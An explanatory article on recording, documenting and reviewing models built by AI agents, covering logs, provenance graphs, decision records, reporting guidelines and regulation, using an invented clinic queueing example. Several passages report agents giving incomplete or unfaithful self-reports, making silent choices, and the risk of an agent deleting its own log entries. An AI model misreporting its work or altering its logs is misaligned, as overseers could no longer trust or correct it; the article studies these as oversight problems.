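# Logs, documentation and human review of models built by AI agents

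## What an AI agent leaves behind when it builds a model

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a shell for typed commands or a numerical solver. Ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, runs each tool call and returns the result to the language model. In 2026 researchers have used agents to build simulations of factories, statistical analyses of stock-market data and models of electrical machines, mostly with no person involved between the request and the result. Anyone who relies on the result has to work out what the agent did from what it left behind: the finished model, some text about it and an automatic log of its actions.

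Here "model" alone means the thing that the agent builds, not the language model behind the agent. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on the quality of analysis, defines a model broadly as a tool for studying or understanding a part of the real world. A model may describe what is, predict what might be, or prescribe what to do. A simulation model imitates a process event by event, for example parts moving through a workshop. An optimisation model expresses a goal and some limits mathematically, and a solver searches for the best plan within those limits. Statistical models estimate quantities from data, and engineering models predict how a device behaves from the equations of its parts. Each of these is used with ordinary software that cleans the data, starts the runs and draws the charts, and a mistake in that software can change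 the answer too.

The running example is an invented clinic with two nurses. Its manager asks an agent to build a queueing simulation (a model of how people arrive, wait and receive service) and to advise whether to hire a third nurse. Ten patients arrive per hour, and a visit averages 10 minutes. The clinic will hire if the mean wait exceeds 20 minutes.

### From the question to the report

A modeller starts with a question, in this case whether to hire. They then develop a concept by deciding what belongs in the model, which certainly includes patients, nurses and a queue, and perhaps the reception desk. They also make choices about the data, such as which weeks of the clinic's appointment book count as normal. They turn the concept into a specification, a set of exact rules that includes how far visits vary around their 10-minute average, and then write code so a computer can run it. They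 calibrate the model by adjusting uncertain values until the output agrees with what the clinic has observed. Finally, they test the model and report the answer to the manager. The Government Analysis Function groups these steps into four stages (engagement and scoping, design, analysis, and delivery and communication) and warns that the stages often repeat or happen out of order.

Until recently, language models played a small part in building simulation models. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) reviewed 22 studies, found in a search last run in March 2025, from a field that simulates many interacting individuals. Twenty of them used the language model at the implementation stage, mostly to generate the simulated people's decisions or speech. Only one study was mainly about generating the simulation's code. In the same year, a panel of simulation researchers expected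 it to take one to two decades before AI could build a model and run the experiments needed to answer a question.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, cite that forecast and compare it with a test of their own. They gave an agent short written descriptions of small production systems and a simulator, SimuLean, which agents operate through commands. In 93 of 108 attempts, the agent's model agreed with a reference model within margins the researchers had set beforehand, typically after about two minutes of work. In a larger case, an agent rebuilt a published model of a robotised welding workshop from a specification of about 2,400 words, tested it, ran an experiment and an optimisation, and wrote the report.

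Agents do similar work on other kinds of model. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents the description of a device and measurements of its behaviour. The agent had to choose a structure, write it in the engineering language Modelica, fit the parameters and judge for itself when the fit was good enough. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data, and each returned a report, its code and a file of estimates. *OptiAgent* (Monteiro, Fagundes and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that turn an optimisation problem in plain language into equations and then into solver code.

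People mostly keep the first and last steps of modelling. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira leave the question, the comparison against the real system and the final decision to the modeller, and give the agent the building and testing in between. That middle part is long. Even a simple finite-element analysis (a standard way to compute stresses in a part) takes dozens of operations, each dependent on the ones before, according to *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper about agents that operate engineering simulation software in place of an engineer. In practice, the agent also interprets the question. One task in the Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira study said "demand has doubled", but the starting model already included the doubled demand. The agents doubled it again in all nine attempts, and none asked what the words meant.

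### The records and who writes them

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It sorts what a session leaves into a stated plan, a log of the agent's actions, and a self-report, which is the agent's closing message to the user. An agent that builds a model also leaves artefacts, which are anything that outlasts the run, such as code, a data file or a chart. Some runs also leave reasoning text, which the language model generates before it acts or answers (also called the chain of thought). Some leave decision records, which are short entries that each record one choice, its alternatives, the stated reason and the evidence.

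| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before or during the work | What the agent announced | Whether the agent did it |
| Reasoning text | The language model, before it acts | Considerations that it put into words | Whether those considerations produced the choice |
| Log | The scaffold, as each call runs | Which tools ran, in what order, with what results | Why the agent made a call, or whether it was right |
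| Decision record | The agent or a person, ideally at the moment of choice | A choice, its alternatives and a reason someone can check | Choices that nobody wrote down |
| Self-report | The agent, at the end | What the agent claims to have done and found | Whatever the agent left out |
| Artefacts | The agent, through its tools | The choices in force in the finished model | Rejected alternatives, and usually reasons |

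The agent does not compose the log, so a reader can check the plan and the self-report against it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did. Together with the artefacts, the log can also provide provenance, the recorded chain that links an output to the inputs, steps and actors behind it.

How much a log reveals depends on the tools, though. In one round of the SimuLean tests, the main agent built its model through commands alone in 53 of 54 attempts, using a median of 49 commands such as "add element" and "connect". An engineer can follow a log of those commands as a construction history. When the same agent programmed six of the tasks in Python instead, it wrote each model as one file of about 100 lines and ran it once or twice, so the log is short and nearly every choice is in the file. All 18 Python attempts passed, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean (a gap small enough to be chance), and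 they used about a thirtieth of the tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Because the method that uses fewer tokens leaves a less readable log, a reviewer of the clinic model should expect to open the code.

Plans and reasoning text are less complete than their names suggest. Agents in the Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sessions often stated a plan twice, once as a task list and once in prose. In the 535 sessions with both, the two overlapped little (a score of 0.275, where 1 means full agreement). The task list comes early and follows the user's request, while the prose plan tends to come later, after the agent has read the code, and covers the next few steps. Reasoning text appeared in only 670 of the 5,851 sessions, and its median length was 40 characters, which is more consistent with a summary than with the original text.

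Decision records are meant to document modelling choices, which are decisions that could defensibly have gone another way and may change the result. Gao and Xiao call such a choice a fork. In one of their examples, agents could legitimately measure trading volume in either dollars or shares, and that choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in their estimates of how volume changed each year. An agent makes a silent decision when it makes such a choice in the code but leaves it out of the accompanying text.

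The log alone does not show the reason for a choice. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. Where a learned model picks the next step, Alnasir asks for a record of at least the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. British government analysts have an older form of record for the same purpose, designed for decisions made by people. Their decisions log describes each decision, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off.

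Of the records an agent leaves, people are most likely to read the self-report, which contains the least information. Self-reports in the Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sessions referred to about one action in eleven. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a report can misdescribe observations, file contents or technical explanations even when the task succeeded.

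Artefacts are harder to dispute, since the model runs on what the files contain. Frochte and Schmidt argue that the delivered model has to be interpretable, rather than the agent's route to it, because the model is what people later read, change and reuse. Some systems produce an artefact for this kind of reading. In *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), one agent writes the mathematical model and another writes the code, so a reader can examine the modelling decisions apart from the programming. Frochte and Schmidt's argument is convincing for an engineer who wants to adapt a motor model to the next product. It is less convincing for the clinic manager, who has one number to act on, because the final code contains one assumption about visit lengths and no trace of two others that the agent may have tried and dropped.

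### What was done, whether it was sound, and why

A reviewer can ask what the agent did, whether that was sound, and why the agent chose it. These questions can have very different answers, as one model from the Frochte and Schmidt study shows. The agent had to model a battery that drives a motor and a load, and its model matched the measurements almost down to the sensor noise, even on experiments the agent had never seen. But the model also created energy, drawing 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy over the first experiment and delivering 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

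In a motor of this type, a single physical constant governs both the voltage and the torque, and the component library offers the coupling as one part with one constant. The file shows that the agent rebuilt the coupling from separate blocks and fitted the constant twice, with two different results. Finding that the model was unsound took a separate check, a power balance at the coupling, which reveals the error immediately. Neither the file nor the power balance can show why the agent used separate blocks.

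The Government Analysis Function divides soundness into verification and validation. Verification means checking that the analysis meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits the people and purpose it is for. A run can look orderly and still fail either check. Apart from a few attempts that hit a usage limit, every failure in the main SimuLean tests was a silent error, in which the model built and ran but gave a wrong answer. In half of those 30 errors, the agent stopped the work stations for the operator's break but not the operator, so the simulator counted the break as busy time. The clinic model could make the same mistake with a nurse's lunch, and the log of that run would still be complete and accurate.

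A "why" question can be about a model's result or about a choice the agent made in building the model. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists the questions users ask about an agent's recommendation: why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. If the clinic manager asks why the simulated wait came out as it did, the answer is in the model's arrivals, visit lengths and nurses. She might also ask why the agent let visit lengths vary as much as it did, and that answer is in whatever produced the choice inside the language model. Decision records and reasoning text give a stated reason, and faithfulness is how closely that reason matches what actually produced the choice. Raza and colleagues caution that reasoning text may not correspond to the internal process, and only experiments can establish how often it does.

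An agent's stated reason for a choice can help a reviewer even when it is unfaithful, meaning that it isn't what led the agent to that choice. For example, if the agent writes that it took the spread of visit lengths from the clinic's own records, the reviewer can check whether the records support that spread.

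## Deciding what the record must show, and to whom

The manager who acts on the clinic model, the analyst who inherits its code and the patient all have an interest in how the agent built it, but they would look for that information in different places. A long run can leave thousands of lines of log that most of them would never open, so keeping everything only postpones the decision about what to show each of them. It is more practical to decide first who will read the record and what each reader has to judge, and then what the agent, the scaffold and the people around them must write down.

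### Five readers and their questions

Raza and colleagues divide the readers of AI agents' records into end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. Users need explanations they can act on, developers need traces for debugging, and auditors need evidence they can reproduce. Raza and colleagues drew this division from the literature and did not test it on actual readers. The list of readers for a model's records should be slightly different, because someone usually inherits the model, and someone who knows the real system should look at the model before anyone relies on it.

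| Reader | Main question | Record that answers it | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller who takes over | What can I change, and what depends on it? | Specification, code, and decision records with the rejected alternatives | Where do I put next year's visit lengths? |
| Independent validator | Does the evidence support this use of the model? | Log, data, test results and a copy that runs | Do I get the same mean wait when I run it myself? |
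| Domain expert | Does the model work the way the real system does? | Assumptions in plain language, a diagram, one simulated day | Do both nurses really go to lunch at noon? |
| Regulator | Who decided what, and did they follow the rules? | Dated documentation, sign-offs, logs of the model in use | Who approved the hiring decision, and on what evidence? |
| Person affected | What part did the model play in what happened to me? | A short explanation and the name of someone to contact | Why did the clinic decide that two nurses were enough? |

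A small clinic may have no regulator interested in its queueing model, and one person may fill several of the other roles. The domain expert is easy to neglect. A nurse, for example, would spot the lunch error at once in a printed timetable of a simulated day, but not in a Python file.

A modeller who takes over a model built by an agent depends more on the record than they would if a colleague had built it. Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Transparency Imperative* that when a model has no documentation, its modellers may be the only people able to justify using it. An agent may not be able to justify its model, because a new session with the same language model has no memory of the work unless someone restores it. Without that memory, the language model can only work out a plausible answer from the code when the modeller asks, for example, why visit lengths follow a certain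 distribution.

### Reviewability

A court can review an official's decision without knowing what the official was thinking. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes this idea from English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons, and applies it to decisions that involve machine learning. English judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly examine the process rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether the body considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and made the decision itself instead of delegating it entirely.

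Cobbe and colleagues use "reviewability" to mean that the people responsible for a system keep technical and organisational records that let others assess the system, its context and its outputs. Those others might check whether the system complies with the law or works as intended. The framework has four stages. Commissioning covers problem definition, impact assessment and procurement. Model building covers data collection, pre-processing, training and testing. Decision-making runs from deployment to the consequences of the decisions, and investigation consists of audit and disclosure.

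This approach suits agent-built models because a reviewer can judge much of the process without working out why the language model preferred one option. For example, the reviewer can check whether the clinic's agent used relevant data by looking at which weeks of the appointment book went into the model. The framework needs one adjustment because Cobbe and colleagues treat model building largely as a series of human decisions, and an agent now makes many of them. They understand accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, that can question the actor and impose consequences. No forum can impose consequences on an agent, so the record has to name a person who will answer for the account, even if the agent drafts it.

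Cobbe and colleagues argue that recorded information should be relevant to the reader, accurate (which includes complete and representative), proportionate in its detail, and comprehensible to the people who will use it. They do not want people to record everything. For example, suppose that patients arrive at the clinic at random and visit lengths vary widely around 10 minutes, following the exponential distribution often used in textbook queue models. The standard formula for a queue with two servers then gives a mean wait of about 23 minutes, and the clinic hires. If every visit lasts exactly 10 minutes, the mean wait is about half that, and the clinic does not hire. Because the spread of visit lengths can change the decision, it deserves an entry with a source and alternatives, which the layout of the chart does not need.

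A record can fail these tests because nobody thought to record something that later matters, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. People can also bury the important part under everything else, either deliberately (strategic opacity) or because they never considered what the reader needed (inadvertent opacity). Giving the clinic manager the agent's whole log would be an example of inadvertent opacity. A partial record may also show a problem but mislead the reviewer about its cause. For example, if the agent deleted the busiest weeks while cleaning the data and the record begins only after that step, a reviewer who finds the simulated waits too short will search the simulation code for an error that isn't there.

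### Traceability, and why disclosure is not enough

Engineers have used the related term traceability for longer, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) compares several definitions of it, which differ in scope. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international software standard, defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. A technical report on configuration management goes further and defines it as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The 2026 paper accepts these definitions but argues that nothing in the records it examined determines whether a stated reason is good enough.

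Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability broadly, as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll also identifies gaps between this requirement and the tools practitioners have. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal more concretely, as being able to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

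In the clinic, narrow traceability would link the 23-minute figure to a particular run, code version and data file. Kroll's version would also link the exponential distribution to the hiring question and to the person who accepted it. Neither guarantees reviewability, which also depends on the reader. The manager could trace every step from the figure back to the appointment book and still be unable to judge any of them.

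Ananny and Crawford (2018) develop this objection in *Seeing without knowing*, which sets out ten limits of transparency. They dispute the common assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. Disclosure achieves little when the people who receive it have no power to act. It also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, though they may lack the time or training. Disclosure can also hide information, as when an organisation that must share its records prints all of them on hundreds of reams of paper. In the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) say there is no algorithmic accountability "without a critical audience".

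The objection applies strongly to a record that people file and never consult. It applies less to a small simulation than to the large public systems Ananny and Crawford had in mind, because the reader can usually run the simulation. Managers will understand the model's weak point better if they set the spread of visit lengths to zero and see the case for a third nurse disappear than if they read about it in an appendix. So the record should include a working copy of the model and its inputs, and somebody needs the time to try it and the authority to object.

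### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this record-keeping, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Others fall on the deployer, who uses the system in their work. An organisation that has an agent build a system for its own use may be both.

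The duties about development are the ones that require the provider to record its reasons. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is meant to optimise, where the data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It must also describe the methods and steps of development, including any pre-trained systems or third-party tools and how the provider used them. An agent that wrote the code seems to fit that description, although the text does not mention such agents. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years.

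Articles 12 and 19 concern logs of the finished system in use. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system performs. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A provider could satisfy Article 12 and still have no record of how an agent built the system. The agent's log is more useful as evidence for the Annex IV documentation, because it can show which steps and tests took place.

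The other two provisions serve people who did not build the system. Article 13 requires enough transparency, along with instructions on the system's capabilities and limits, for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but this duty does not obviously extend to explaining why an agent preferred one probability distribution to another during development.

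Whether any of this applies to an agent-built model depends on what the model is and how people use it. It must first count as an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The clinic simulation runs on fixed rules and would probably fall outside the Act if an analyst had written them. But an agent wrote them, and the recital does not make clear whether the exclusion still applies.

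Belfrage and colleagues concluded that agent-based models (whose "agents" are simulated individuals, not AI agents) can meet the definition, but that much depends on how courts interpret autonomy, since an analyst normally supervises the runs and interprets the results. They advise policy modellers to assume that the Act applies. This is a sensible reason to document a model well, but the definition alone doesn't support it as a reading of the law, because the duties described above apply only to high-risk AI systems.

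That second condition depends on use. Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. A model that ranked applicants for a nursing job would fall under recruitment, but the clinic's model for deciding whether to hire a nurse is not on the list. The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. A model inside a lift's safety controls might count as one, but an agent-built stress model that an engineer consults while designing the lift is not part of the lift.

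The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A team that has an agent build such a system today has time before the first date, but it can't later record the reasons for choices that nobody wrote down.

### Guidance for banks in the United States

Banks have documented and validated models for longer than most organisations. People still often cite SR 11-7, the American supervisory letter of April 2011 on model risk, but the three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

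The 2011 letter called for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The new guidance has only a short passage on documentation, mostly about continuity of operations and tracking recommendations. For an analyst who inherits an agent's model, the 2011 standard remains the better test. The new guidance is more demanding about validation. Validators are to assess and document the model's design, including "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". The guidance also keeps the principle of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed.

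The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Suppose an agent writes a regression that predicts loan losses. The guidance covers the regression because it is an ordinary statistical model, but the footnote excludes the agent that chose its variables. The validator therefore has principles for examining those choices, but for examining the agent has only a general statement that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

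Regulators have since started to address that gap. On the day the new guidance came out, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it would request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By October, the agencies were asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to unnamed sources in the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

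In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". One consideration in the framework, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, is keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. The framework creates no new requirements, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, often saying what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework also concentrates on AI in everyday banking, such as payments, credit decisions and fraud detection. Nobody yet requires a bank to apply the same test to an agent that builds models, but a bank could reasonably do so by checking whether someone could reconstruct the significant modelling choices from the records.

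### What modelling fields already expect

Modellers' own reporting guidelines describe the contents of a model in more detail than any of the legal texts. Belfrage and colleagues sort model documentation into the specification of the model, reports of verification and validation, and the reporting of results. The guidelines below differ in how they divide this material and in whether modellers must justify the model or only describe it.

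The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which Volker Grimm and colleagues published in 2006, is the most prominent documentation format for agent-based models. Modellers use it to describe the model's purpose, its entities and their variables, the order of events, the starting conditions, the input data and each submodel. The description should be complete enough for someone else to rebuild the model. A 2020 revision added places for the rationale behind the design and for evidence that the model suits its purpose. Modellers use TRACE, a companion format by some of the same authors, to document how they developed and tested a model. In its section on evaluating the conceptual model, they list and defend their simplifying assumptions.

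The STRESS guidelines, by Thomas Monks and colleagues (2019), would suit the clinic best, because one of their three versions is for simulations of queues and other event-by-event processes. The checklist covers objectives, logic, data, experiments, implementation and access to the code. It includes choices that an agent could easily make without telling anyone, such as removing outliers or filling gaps in the data with assumptions. But it mostly covers facts rather than the reasons behind them. The clinic could complete the data section by stating that visit lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, without explaining why.

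System dynamics represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. Hazhir Rahmandad and John Sterman's 2012 reporting guidelines for the method have two levels. The minimum level covers what another researcher needs to reproduce the model and its results. The preferred level adds the sources behind the equations and the logic of each nontrivial formulation. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that accompany trained machine-learning models. They describe a model's intended use, its training and evaluation data, and its performance for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues expect developers to explain why they chose particular measures and evaluation data, but not why they designed the model as they did.

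| Guideline | Kind of model | Description | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Agent-based | Full structure and rules | Since the 2020 revision |
| TRACE | Ecological and agent-based | Development, testing and analysis | Yes, especially for simplifying assumptions |
| STRESS | Event-by-event, agent-based, system dynamics | Logic, data, experiments, software | Few |
| Rahmandad and Sterman | System dynamics and other simulations | Equations, parameters, experiments | At the preferred level only |
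| Model cards | Machine learning | Intended use, data, performance | For the evaluation, not the design |

People don't always follow documentation guidelines. Belfrage and colleagues examined 34 publications on agent-based models in policy-making. They counted a model's specification as documented if its authors had supplied a protocol such as ODD or had uploaded the model to a public repository. Even with that generous rule, they concluded that such models frequently lack adequate documentation.

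Software can now produce much of the descriptive part. *Increasing Model Transparency in System Dynamics Models* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) presents SDM-Doc, a tool that reads a finished model and generates a report on its variables, equations and feedback loops. The report also includes graphs of the model's nonlinear relationships and warnings about numbers typed directly into equations. In *Code-First System Dynamics* (Alexander), a language model writes the simulation in Python under fixed conventions, and software then derives the diagrams from the code. An agent could also fill in most of the STRESS checklist from the files it has written.

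Anyone with the finished model can repeat all of these methods later, but none of them can recover reasons that nobody recorded. SDM-Doc can warn that an equation contains the bare number 0.87, but whoever put it there has to say whether it came from a measurement, a textbook or a guess. A team with limited time should therefore have the agent record its reasons and the options it rejected as it works, and leave most of the description to be generated at the end.

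None of the five guidelines covers the agent's part in the work. They were written for human modellers, who presumably knew which decisions were theirs. A team could name the language model and its version under the STRESS item on software, but there is no item for the instructions the agent received, the versions it built and discarded, or whether a person read the code. The guidelines also don't separate the agent's choices from a person's. A clinic manager who chose the exponential distribution from her own records, after comparing it with two others, could submit the same completed checklist as a manager who never learned that her agent had used it by default. For each choice that could change the decision, the record also needs to show who or what made the choice and which person, if any, checked it before the clinic relied on the answer.

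## Logging the agent's actions and tracing each output to its sources

To trace the clinic's 23-minute wait back to the appointment book, a validator needs log entries that identify each action's inputs and outputs exactly, and some assurance that nobody has changed the entries since they were written.

### What a log entry contains

Each log entry describes one action, such as a command or a file edit. The table shows the first three entries from an invented, much simplified run for the clinic.

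| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 March, 09:02:11 | 09:05:40 | 09:06:03 |
| Run and parent step | Run 12, manager's request | Run 12, step 1 | Run 12, step 2 |
| Actor | AI agent (language model version 2026-02-14, prompt version 4) | Same | Same |
| Tool and arguments | Python, with a short cleaning script | File editor, create `sim.py` | Shell, `python sim.py --nurses 2 --seed 7` |
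| Files read (hash) | `appointments.csv` (a41f) | None | `sim.py` (5be8), `visits.csv` (90c2) |
| Files written (hash) | `visits.csv` (90c2) | `sim.py` (5be8) | `waits.csv` (e730) |
| Result | Kept 48 of 52 weeks | Saved 96 lines | Mean wait 23 minutes |
| Approval | Manager, for access to patient records | None required | None required |

The parent step is the one that led to the current step. In a run with a single agent, it is usually the previous entry in the log, but when several agents work at the same time, neighbouring entries may be unrelated.

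The actor field needs the exact version of the language model because providers often offer a model under a general name and change which version that name refers to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for such records, has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded. Its examples are `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`, and the validator could identify the exact version only from the second. The prompt version identifies the standing instructions the team gave the agent. If a person edits `sim.py` by hand, the actor field should contain that person's name.

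A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The agent might save five versions of `visits.csv` in an afternoon, but only one of them has the hash 90c2 (real hashes are much longer), so the validator can tell which version the simulation read. She can't recover the file from its hash, so the clinic also has to keep the file.

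An approval should state what the person approved. In entry 1, the manager let the agent read patient records. She did not approve leaving out four weeks of data, and might not know about it, but "approved: yes" alone would suggest that she did. Entry 2 required no approval, although its 96 lines include the exponential distribution.

### Why the scaffold should write the log

An agent could fill in this table itself, but the log would then be a self-report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and sorts the records by origin. The running software emits some of them, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. The survey rates the declared records as the weakest. For example, an agent may cite a document that does not support its claim.

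An agent writing from memory could also leave out a command that failed, or give the wrong version of its own language model, which it usually can't observe. The scaffold runs every tool call, so it can log each one as it happens without relying on the agent's account. It should store the log where the agent's tools can't reach it. Otherwise, an agent with shell access could change or delete entries, perhaps by accident while cleaning up files.

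The scaffold can't observe everything either. It records a shell command and its printed output, but not what the program did in between. If `sim.py` tries 30 distributions and prints only the best, the log has one entry for all 30. To fill in the rows for files, the scaffold can hash the working folder before and after a command to find out which files the command wrote. To find out which files it read, the scaffold has to monitor file access through the operating system or run the command in an isolated folder that holds only the declared inputs.

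Some organisations also log from a gateway, a server that sits between agents and the models and tools they call. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial example, in public preview, which records every model or tool call that passes through it. The record of a tool call includes the identity behind it and whether it was completed, ended in an error or broke a policy. The only change to the agent's software is the gateway's address. This is convenient for a company with hundreds of agents, but a simulation that runs on the modeller's own computer does not pass through the gateway as a call. For model building, the gateway's log is more useful as a second record to compare with the scaffold's log.

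### Following an output back to its sources

The entries become easier to search when software turns them into a provenance graph, a network of files and steps with labelled links. Most such graphs use PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens, such as a simulation run. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the clinic manager as well as the AI agent. The main links for the clinic are:

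- `waits.csv` *wasGeneratedBy* the simulation run
- the simulation run *used* `sim.py` and `visits.csv`
- `visits.csv` *wasGeneratedBy* the data cleaning
- the data cleaning *used* `appointments.csv`
- the data cleaning *wasAssociatedWith* the AI agent

The links point backwards in time, so the validator can follow them from the waiting times to the appointment book. Software can also follow them forwards, so if a receptionist discovers that the appointment book lacks Saturdays, the graph shows which results to recalculate.

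"Used" means only that an activity took the file as an input, not that the contents affected the outcome. Suppose `sim.py` opens `visits.csv` but ignores it because the agent typed the 10-minute average directly into the code. The graph would be the same as if the script had relied on the data. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish use, dependence and support. A step depends on an input if a different input would have changed the step, and an input supports a result if it justifies that result. Establishing dependence usually requires an experiment. Here, the validator could double the visit lengths in a copy of `visits.csv`, rerun `sim.py` with that copy and see whether the wait changes.

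PROV has no terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) added these terms because agent frameworks that recorded prompts and responses typically kept them apart from the record of the surrounding scientific work. In PROV-AGENT, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution and language model call is an activity. Prompts, responses and scientific data are entities, as are details such as which processor ran a task and how heavily the task used it.

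Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, for agents whose tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the tool server starts, Flowcept creates a record for the agent. The programmer adds a one-line marker, called a decorator, above the code of each tool. Whenever the tool runs, Flowcept stores its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. If the tool calls a language model, a wrapper stores the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. Flowcept links the tool's execution to that call with the PROV relation *wasInformedBy*. Ordinary tasks such as simulations get a similar marker, so one graph contains both the agent's steps and the scientific steps.

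The researchers designed their test case around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer as the printer deposits it. A physics model predicts what different control decisions would do to the coming layers, and an analysis routine scores the options. An agent tool then asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to choose one, partly on the basis of its earlier decisions. A bad choice at one layer can therefore affect all later ones, and a print may have thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues give five example queries:

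1. What is the full history of a given decision, back to the first input data?
2. What did the agent decide at layer 2, what scores did the options have, and what was the reasoning?
3. What were the prompt and the response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later activities?
5. Where did faulty data come from, and how did they spread?

For the first query, the software traces the decision back to the tool execution that generated it. That execution used the scores, the physics model's output and the decision for the previous layer. From the scores and the output, the software continues back through the evaluation and the physics model to the sensor data and the experiment's settings. For the fifth query, it follows the same links backwards to find the cause, then forwards to find the damage.

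The evaluation shows little more than that these queries are possible. Souza and colleagues ran them on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They don't report how much the recording slowed the work, or whether people found errors faster with the graph. Their software stored only an ID and a name for the agent, although the scheme can also hold its tools' versions. The "reasoning" in the second query comes from the language model's response, so it is declared evidence in Wang and colleagues' terms.

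Alnasir adds that the scheme is mainly for agents based on large general-purpose models. A scientific workflow may also use decisions from a trained classifier or a fast approximation of a simulation, which have no prompt. For these models, the record of each decision should also cover how the software prepared the input.

### Rebuilding the links from an ordinary log

PROV-AGENT works only if somebody sets it up before the run. Many teams will have just a chronological log of tool calls. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that rebuilds the graph of outputs and calls from such a log. It collects identifying strings from the result of each call, such as file names, web addresses and storage IDs. When one of those strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the prototype links the earlier output to that call.

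In a second pass, the software looks for weaker evidence, such as a value or column name that appears in an early result and again in a later argument, and stores these matches as candidate links. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to real steps, follow chronological order and fit the format. The finished graph keeps exact links, candidate links and the language model's edits distinct.

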